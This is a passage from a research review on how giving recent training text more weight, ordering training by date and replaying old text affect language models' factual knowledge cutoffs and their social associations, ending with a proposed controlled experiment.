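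Training in date order already makes old text count for less, as a simple learner's decaying memory does, and exponential replay discounts it a second time. By the final update, the exponential rule takes a quarter of the tokens from the ten months just before the new one, which the model trained on recently and has had little time to forget. A month from five years back, which the model has had plenty of time to forget, gets 0.08% of the tokens under the exponential rule and 0.27% under the flat one.

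On documentation for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, however, the exponential rule did better than the 70% rule on both current and older versions. The result also does not count against using a half-life in a model trained from scratch on shuffled text, where the order of training does not itself give older text less weight.

### When old text improves new answers

Li and colleagues tested several subjects separately, including PyTorch. For two question-and-answer sites, they measured how well the models predicted answers the asker had accepted. For two software libraries, they used the official documentation of successive releases. The table shows the scores for the period closest to the end of each model's training, again relative to the model trained on everything.

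| Test | No replay | Half new, half old | All months equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming) | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Mathematics questions | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

Replaying old text made the models worse on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. PyTorch came out in 2016, so if a rule treats all months alike, much of each update goes to pages from before the library existed. More surprisingly, replay also made the models worse at *older* Stack Overflow answers. Evidently the early crawls contained little that helped with programming questions of any date.

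For mathematics, old text improved predictions of the newest answers. One reason is that mathematics changes slowly, so a good explanation from 2014 is still good. Another is that older crawls probably held more relevant pages, and those from before February 2016 were the most useful for these questions. NumPy, an older library for numerical work, shows a similar pattern. Without replay, the models got better at NumPy until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it.

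A crawl's date therefore reflects both how old the text is and which parts of the web the crawler happened to cover, and the two are hard to separate. Using a short half-life discards outdated pages, but also text on subjects that newer crawls cover thinly. Li and colleagues suggest giving the new month about half of each update, or slightly more, as a compromise that does not do badly on any one subject. None of the four subjects gets its best score from that setting alone.

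The models forgot facts less than they forgot old web text in general. Li and colleagues compared successive copies of Wikipedia, sorted passages into changed and unchanged ones, and measured perplexity on the proper nouns. Without replay, the models were 1.8% worse than the comparison model on older versions of the changed passages and 2.6% worse on the unchanged ones, compared with 8.5% worse on web text as a whole. Much of what a model forgets about an old crawl may be the crawl's formatting and mix of sites.

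Oddly, the models' scores on a given month's articles in the Wikipedia test often peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl, even without replay. New facts can evidently take a long time to reach a model through the web.

### Why knowledge lags behind the stated cutoff

Cheng and colleagues had already found that a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its reported one. RedPajama, for example, matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Their test used monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.

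"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" gives two reasons why a model's knowledge can be older than its newest training data. New crawls contain many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss a lot of them. Two copies of an article that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers can both survive. The RefinedWeb data set, for example, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site but still included copies of its articles from other websites. Although the crawls ran to February 2023, a model trained only on this data matched Wikipedia articles from around January 2020.

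The delay did not appear for all kinds of text. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on *New York Times* articles, which mostly stay unchanged after publication, with three models whose crawls ended in 2020. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as expected from the stated cutoff. Unlike a revised article, a new story has no outdated copies that could outweigh the current version in the training data.

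An invented example shows how lopsided that competition can be. A basketball team changes its coach at the start of 2023. Each year from 2018 on, websites publish 100 pages that name the team's coach at the time, and every page stays online. A developer trains a model on five crawls, taken at the end of each year from 2020 to 2024.

| Crawl | Pages with the old coach | Pages with the new coach |
|---|---|---|
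| 2020 | 300 | 0 |
| 2021 | 400 | 0 |
| 2022 | 500 | 0 |
| 2023 | 500 | 100 |
| 2024 | 500 | 200 |
| All five | 2,200 | 300 |

Two of the five crawls come from after the change, but only 12% of the pages name the new coach. Removing duplicate pages would raise the figure to 200 out of 700, or 29%. Using the 2024 crawl alone gives the same share, so no half-life based on crawl dates can do better. Weighting pages by publication date could do better, since every page written in 2023 or 2024 names the new coach.

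A language model need not reproduce these shares if the pages show when they were written. A model can also have outdated facts even if it estimates the date well. In the current-year study, models' verb tenses switched within about ten months of the end of their training data.

There is some direct evidence that a developer can close the gap by giving new text more weight. Three of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were trained on the Pile, a collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. All three matched that month sharply. A version of one of these models trained without the extra copies had no sharp match and an earlier effective cutoff. Tripling the newest version is a crude form of recency weighting by sampling, and it worked because the developers knew exactly which text was new.

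### Training in date order

Developers who cannot pick out the newest version of every page can at least train on the newest crawls last. In May 2026, Fabre and colleagues compared their model, trained on text in date order, with one of the same design trained on shuffled text. After training on 2.5 trillion tokens each, the two models did about equally well on general tests of language and knowledge.

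To test factual knowledge, the researchers wrote four-option questions, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. The questions covered 7,167 combinations of a subject and a relation whose answer had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Most of the wrong options were right answers for other years. Guessing would score about 25%.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and little better than guessing on those about 2024, although it was trained on crawls from 2020 to 2024. Fabre and colleagues suspect that the model favoured older facts because they appeared in crawl after crawl, as the old coach does in the table. The ordered model scored 38.6% on questions about 2024 and 32.4% on those about 2020. Versions of it saved at the end of each year's text were consistently most accurate on the year just before their text ended.

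The shuffled text came from 2020 to 2024, because the researchers had trained that model before the project began, while the ordered text came from 2018 to 2025. To make the comparison fairer, they used only questions up to 2024. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people in 2025 wrote a lot about who won and who was hired in 2024, and only the ordered model was trained on that text.

The ordered model's saved versions give a better comparison. The version from the end of 2024 had seen no later text than the shuffled model, and it was most accurate on 2023, where the shuffled model's accuracy was already declining. The ordered model also used less text from each year, about 315 billion tokens compared with perhaps 500 billion for the shuffled model, if the shuffled text was spread evenly across the years. Training in chronological order therefore probably does make a model's facts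 more recent, but the size of the advantage for 2024 is uncertain.

Better text in recent crawls could be another explanation. Fabre and colleagues took the ordered model as it stood after 2021 and ran the last stage of its training on text from 2024 instead of 2021, which raised its average score on general tests from 71.7% to 73.2%. Newer crawls therefore seem to be better training material in general. This may explain some of the height of the latest peaks, but it cannot explain why the peak moved forward each year with the training text.

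Several openly available models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen, scored lower on questions about recent years, much as the shuffled model did. Larger models of the same family scored higher in every year, but their scores fell just as steadily. Training cutoffs partly explain the decline on the latest questions. Llama 3.1's training text, for example, ends in December 2023, so it is unlikely to show who won an award in 2024.

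Even the ordered model, which did better, chose the wrong answer to more than 60% of the questions about its best year. The questions also cover a narrow range of facts. About three quarters of those for 2024 concern sports teams, coaches or awards, where one name replaces another on a known date.

### The price in older facts

The ordered model gained recent facts but lost some older ones, and Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to recover them. In one, they averaged the parameters of the versions saved in different years, hoping the result would retain some facts from each. An equal average scored 24.6% on questions about 2024, no better than guessing, and 29.7% on questions about 2018, below the final model's 34.1%.

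They also tried replay, mixing new text from 2025 with an equal amount from 2020 in the last 30,000 steps of training, about 5% of the total. The model recovered a little of the older knowledge on the multiple-choice questions but none when it had to write its own answer, and its scores for 2021 to 2025 fell. Changing the proportions only moved the losses from one period to another.

That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose half-and-half rule removed nearly all of the forgetting with only a small downside, but the methods were very different. Li and colleagues replayed text from every earlier month in every update, so their model never went long without it, whereas Fabre and colleagues replayed text from a single year, once, at the end. They had also filtered the 2020 text to keep mainly educational material, which is unlikely to mention who was coaching the Charlotte Hornets.

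## Does later training text change a model's social associations?

Training on newer text gives a model more recent facts, but researchers have to test separately whether it changes the model's social associations. In several studies, they have trained models on text from different periods and measured how each one links social groups with jobs, traits and acts. In all of these studies, they started with a finished model already trained on modern text and trained it further on text from a chosen period.

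### Seven decades of bestsellers

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues collected 593 popular novels published between 1950 and 2019, with 64 to 97 per decade. Most came from the *Publishers Weekly* bestseller lists. They cut the novels into segments of about 8,000 tokens and turned each segment into a sentence-completion exercise. They then fine-tuned three chat models, all now superseded, separately on each decade's exercises.

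They elicited associations with 21 unfinished sentences that describe a role without hinting at who fills it, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Each model completed each sentence 50 times. GPT-4 then sorted the answers by gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. People checked 50 of these classifications and found 46 correct.

After training on novels from the 1950s, Llama 3 made the chief executive a man in 60% of its answers and a woman in 8%. With novels from the 2010s, the figures were 42% and 22%. Most of the other answers left the gender unclear. Between the same two sets of novels, the share of answers in which a Muslim had defaced a public monument rose from 22% to 48%. Madhusudan and colleagues write that such trends were consistent across all three models, but their full results are less uniform. Each cell in the table gives the share for the 1950s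 and then for the 2010s.

| Answer | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive is a man | 60% → 42% | 60% → 42% | 70% → 46% |
| The chief executive is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| The nurse is a woman | 74% → 76% | 82% → 74% | 76% → 76% |
| A woman keeps the house | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
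| The brilliant mathematician is Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |
| A Muslim defaced the monument | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |
| Muslims hand out food to the needy | 16% → 42% | 48% → 36% | 18% → 50% |

The share of male chief executives falls in all three models, from an average of 63% to 43%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in female chief executives in Llama 3 is less certain because it is an increase from four answers to eleven. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The article also links a jump from 4% to 12% in the 1990s with third-wave feminism, but that is an increase from two answers to six. Its significance tests compare categories within a prompt, such as men with women, not decades.

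All three models made the nurse a woman in roughly three quarters of their answers for both decades, so they showed nothing like the fall from 90% to 60% in the invented example.

The headline figure for Islam is hard to interpret because part of the change may come from the models mentioning Islam more often in any role. After training on later novels, Llama 3 and Mixtral also gave Muslims the charitable role much more often. The results for a prompt about credit card fraud are more consistent with a hostile association. Llama 3 never named Islam in response to that prompt after training on novels from the 1950s, but it did so in 72% of answers after training on novels from the 2000s and 40% after training on those from the 2010s. Gemini never named Islam in more than 4% of answers.

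### What fine-tuning shows about pretraining

Madhusudan and colleagues found that the 1950s novels do not contain the term "CEO" when they trained static embeddings on the books and got no vector for it. A fine-tuned model can still answer questions about CEOs, which they consider an advantage of their method. But its answers must combine what it learned about chief executives in pretraining with what it learned about men and women in general from the novels.

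They also argue that the books, and not the original models, determine the results, because the three models ended up with similar averages. For instance, all three made nurses women in 69% to 73% of answers. But models that had learned from similar web text would probably agree about nurses even without training on the novels. The models did differ on credit card fraud, a topic where the original models might have differed too. Averaged over the decades, Llama 3 named Islam in 32% of its answers about it and Gemini in 2%, although both had trained on the same books.

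The study does show that a small amount of text can substantially change an association learned in pretraining. Each decade probably has about nine million tokens, whereas pretraining uses trillions. The article gives each decade more than 7,772 segments, but that would mean almost a million tokens per novel for the 1950s. That segment count is probably for the whole corpus, which gives a normal 105,000 tokens per novel. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021) likewise found that stereotypes can shift quickly when a model is fine-tuned on news sources.

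Fine-tuning is still a poor proxy for recency weighting. The novels came last in training, and the last text a model learns from has an outsized influence. Applying a half-life to a shuffled pretraining corpus gives recent text a larger share but does not put it last. Fine-tuning a chat model on novels may also undo some of its post-training, which would change its answers regardless of when the books were published. Many of the books were probably already in the pretraining data, since 59% of the 1950s titles and 92% of the 2000s titles are in Books3, a collection developers have used for pretraining.

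### Eleven decades of film

Bertsch, Oh and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data*, using BERT, an older Google model that predicts hidden words. They continued its pretraining on film subtitles, making one model for each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s. They tested the models with six versions of the association test that work on whole sentences. A positive effect size means male names or words are closer than female ones to careers, mathematics or science. The original BERT had no significant association on any of the six tests. The table gives the average of the six effect sizes for each decade.

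| 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.59 | −0.34 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.09 |

The associations are clearly weaker in later films, but most of the drop happens at once, around 1930. Sound replaced silent film around then, and Hollywood adopted the Hays Code, a set of rules that discouraged social commentary. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the code kept questions about women's roles out of scripts. If so, the 1930s model got the lowest score because films avoided the subject. A developer who chose training text by this score would prefer 1930s dialogue to 2010s dialogue.

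In contrast to the gender results, the models showed more evidence of racial bias after the 1960s, although most of these effects shrank again in the 1990s and 2000s. A developer in 1975 who favoured recent films would probably have reduced a model's gender associations but strengthened its racial ones.

### Does the matching decade fit best?

If training text reflects the norms of its time, a model trained on 1990s text should match what people thought in the 1990s. To test this, Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, trained four small models further on 30.6 million words of American text from the 1990s, and compared the models' gender associations for adjectives with a survey of stereotypes published in 1990. Before this training, every layer of every model matched the survey less well than a simple word2vec embedding of the same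 1990s text, which explained about 10% of the variation. After it, BERT's lower layers matched the survey better than word2vec did. GPT-2, the model most similar to today's chat models, improved least.

The experiment had no model trained on another decade, so it can't show that the date of the text produced the improvement. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) makes that comparison by continuing BERT's pretraining on single decades from the 1910s to the 2010s, and on a pool that began in the 1950s and grew by a decade at a time. Text that matched a survey's date did not always produce the best fit. Models trained on the growing pool behaved much like those trained on single decades, but were slower to reflect major historical events. This lag is the most direct support so far for the idea that retaining old text delays changes in a model's associations. The study also found reversals and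 oscillations in those associations, so a shorter delay would not always be an improvement.

Comparisons with the workforce were less informative. Models that better fit the occupations of one decade also better fit those of the others (the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s), probably because jobs with many women in one decade usually still had many women in the next. A correlation depends on the order and spacing of the jobs, so it would not change if they all shifted toward women by the same amount.

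### Tweets and two centuries of American text

In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested language models for social biases. The models were based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and their developers had updated them every three months on posts from Twitter, now X. The researchers compared versions from March 2020 to September 2022. To cover a longer period, they ran the same tests on other RoBERTa models trained further on American text from 1810 to 2000, with one score for each decade.

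They used two sets of test sentences. For CrowS-Pairs, crowd workers in the United States wrote pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype about a disadvantaged group and one without it. StereoSet contrasts stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements about gender, race, religion and profession. With $M$ pairs, the score is the percentage in which the model finds the stereotypical sentence $S^{st}$ more likely than its counterpart $S^{at}$:

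$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{M}\sum \mathbb I\bigl(L(S^{st})>L(S^{at})\bigr),$$

where $L$ measures how likely a sentence is and $\mathbb I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50 is supposed to mean no bias. In the table, SD is the standard deviation over time.

| Test and type of bias | Twitter, mean | Twitter, SD | 1810–2000, mean | 1810–2000, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, overall | 57.2 | 1.09 | 49.9 | 1.11 |
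| StereoSet, gender | 58.0 | 2.47 | 47.9 | 3.88 |
| StereoSet, race | 56.3 | 1.02 | 49.3 | 2.20 |
| StereoSet, religion | 56.0 | 4.81 | 57.2 | 7.65 |
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 45.9 | 1.41 | 47.8 | 3.59 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 48.6 | 2.23 | 45.7 | 2.65 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race and skin colour | 38.5 | 5.77 | 50.6 | 8.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 62.6 | 5.36 | 54.6 | 12.74 |

The overall scores are fairly stable in both series, but the scores for particular types of bias change much more. The Twitter models' StereoSet score for religion rose from 51 to 63 in two years. Some of these changes cancel out in the overall score. On CrowS-Pairs, the Twitter models' scores for race and for sexual orientation had a correlation of −0.81. A stable overall score therefore doesn't show that the date of the text makes no difference.

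It is less clear how much of the movement comes from the text. Zhou and colleagues checked the tweets with a program that sorts them into positive and negative. The negative share of tweets with female names had a standard deviation of 2.03 points across the quarters, compared with 0.16 across random samples from a single quarter, so the tweets did change. This check seems to contain an error, since male names score about 60 in the random samples but about 30 in the full data for the same months. Because of the cost, the researchers did not repeat the check on the models, so some of the movement may come from chance differences between training runs.

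### What the tests measure

Models trained further on two centuries of American text averaged 49.3 and 50.6 on tests of racial bias, where an unbiased model would score about 50. That text includes decades of slavery and segregation, so a more plausible explanation than a lack of bias is that the tests do not suit these models. The tests date from around 2020, and a model trained on prose from 1850 may have no consistent response to a modern sentence about a modern stereotype. It would then choose almost at random and also score about 50.

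The tests also give conflicting results on the same models. On race, the Twitter series scores 38.5 on CrowS-Pairs, a preference for the anti-stereotypical sentence, and 56.3 on StereoSet, a preference for the stereotypical one. Zhou and colleagues point out that CrowS-Pairs concentrates on skin colour, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gender and religion scores also fall on opposite sides of 50 in the two tests. They also cite a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in such datasets by Blodgett and others.

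The formula counts a pair the same whether the model strongly prefers one sentence or barely does, so a prejudice could weaken greatly without changing the score. The score for a small category is also sensitive to the choice of sentences. With 100 pairs, that choice alone gives a standard error of about five points, as large as most of the swings in the table. Zhou and colleagues resampled the dates, not the pairs, so their confidence intervals do not include this error.

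A score can even improve because a model has lost information. Bertsch and colleagues prompted BERT to describe how a lesbian person in a wheelchair feels, and its suggestions included "isolated", "helpless" and "trapped". After training on films from all decades, its suggestions included "right", "good" and "great". The researchers suspect that BERT lost some information about words for gender and disability because film dialogue so rarely uses them. If recent training text seldom mentions a group, the same loss could make a model appear to reflect new norms.

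Surveys of people are only a partial solution, because each one records a single moment. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), which compares models with such a survey, notes that training data probably mixes attitudes from many years. A mismatch could mean that the model's associations are older than the survey's, or only that the people who wrote the training text differ from those surveyed.

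### No direct test of recency weighting

No published experiment appears to have varied how strongly training favours recent text and then measured social associations. *When More Data Is Not Enough* comes closest with its growing pool of text, but enlarging the pool changes the amount of text as well as its average age, and the paper treats every decade in the pool equally.

The better evidence on facts does not fill this gap, because training rewards a corrected fact much more than a corrected proportion. In the nurse example, correcting a model's 84% to the recent 60% reduces the average loss on each pronoun in recent text by

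$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.84}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.16}\approx0.16.$$

In the basketball coach example, a model that follows the share of pages gives the new name a probability of 12%. Learning the right answer reduces the loss by up to $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.1$ at each mention, about 13 times as much as for nurses. A model could therefore be up to date on coaches well before it is up to date on nurses.

A newer model doesn't necessarily have more up-to-date social associations either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion using 8,000 pictures of people at work. On average, the pictures underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points relative to the American workforce, depending on the generation. Image models are only an analogy for language models, and the generations differ in much more than the age of their training data.

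### The missing experiment

A direct test would need about thirty years of text with reliable dates of writing, such as newspapers, novels, parliamentary debates and forum posts. The mix of sources would have to be the same each year, or a shift from newspapers to forums could be mistaken for a change in norms. Ending the collection in 2022 would keep out most AI-written text. The texts in ProgressGym have a creation year, but too many are legal documents. Researchers would set aside part of each year's text for measurement.

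They would then train models from scratch on the same number of tokens of shuffled text. These models would differ only in how fast the weight given to older text decays: with a half-life of 1.4, 6 or 20 years, or not at all. They would also train one model with equal weights and a date in front of every text, to test the main alternative.

Shortening the half-life also reduces the variety of the text. At 1.4 years, thirty years of text provide only about as much evidence as four equally weighted years. To separate this effect from the age of the text, each half-life needs a twin model that gets the same weights after someone has shuffled the dates at random. Let $S_h$ be an association in the model with half-life $h$ and real dates, $R_h$ the same association in its twin, and $T$ the figure in the latest year's reserved text. The gain from recency is

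$$D_h=|R_h-T|-|S_h-T|.$$

If recent writers use "she" for nurses 60% of the time, the twin uses it 75% of the time and the real model 66%, then the twin is off by 15 points and the real model by 6. The gain is the difference, nine points. A negative gain would mean that favouring recent text had moved the model away from current usage.

The main measure should use the same scale for text and model. Researchers could take held-out sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, and compare how often the pronoun is "she" with the average probability the model gives "she" at the same points. They should repeat this with sentences that give no clue to their date, where a pooled association is most likely to show. They also need to test associations that have moved in different directions, including the link between Muslims and terrorism, which strengthened in American news after 2001, and to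 cover some groups that writers seldom mention.

Other measures would show whether a change in usage reaches attitudes:

- A survey from the final year, with the same adjectives and groups, would show whether the model is closer to living people as well as to recent text.
- Moral questions would have to make sense throughout the period. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which compares a model of 1930 with people today, kept 12 out of about 420 candidate questions, partly for this reason.
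- Paired sentences in different dialects would test covert associations, which can persist when a model's answers about a named group improve.
- Neutral prompts would show how often a model brings up a group unasked. The Polish models produced antisemitic text when given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", but a prompt like that only shows what a model can say.

Fifty answers per prompt would be too few to reliably detect a five-percentage-point difference between two models with rates near 50%. Researchers would need about 1,600 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With open models, they can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly, but they still need several training runs for each setting. Ge and colleagues used ten random seeds for BERT and found that the fit to their records varied by only about 0.01.

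Post-training also needs a control, because its text has associations of its own. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) shows one way to study this, by measuring the same associations at four successive stages of OLMo 3, whose developers have released the training data. In one of the post-training datasets, most of the 15 occupations studied appear mainly with men. Measuring every model before and after identical post-training would show whether any gain from recent text survives.

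The necessary training is feasible. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to four billion parameters on a trillion tokens filtered by date. *StoriesLM* (Sarkar, 2024) offers 125 smaller models, each trained on a longer run of historical text than the one before. Both series move the cutoff forward without reducing the weight of older text, so they provide methods for testing whether favouring recent text corrects outdated associations, but they don't settle the question.

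A cheaper first step would be to run the association measures on existing models. Anyone with access could do this now with the paired models from the study of five-year windows, Li and colleagues' replay models, and Fabre and colleagues' ordered and shuffled models. However, these projects date their text by when it was crawled, and none includes a matching model trained with random dates.
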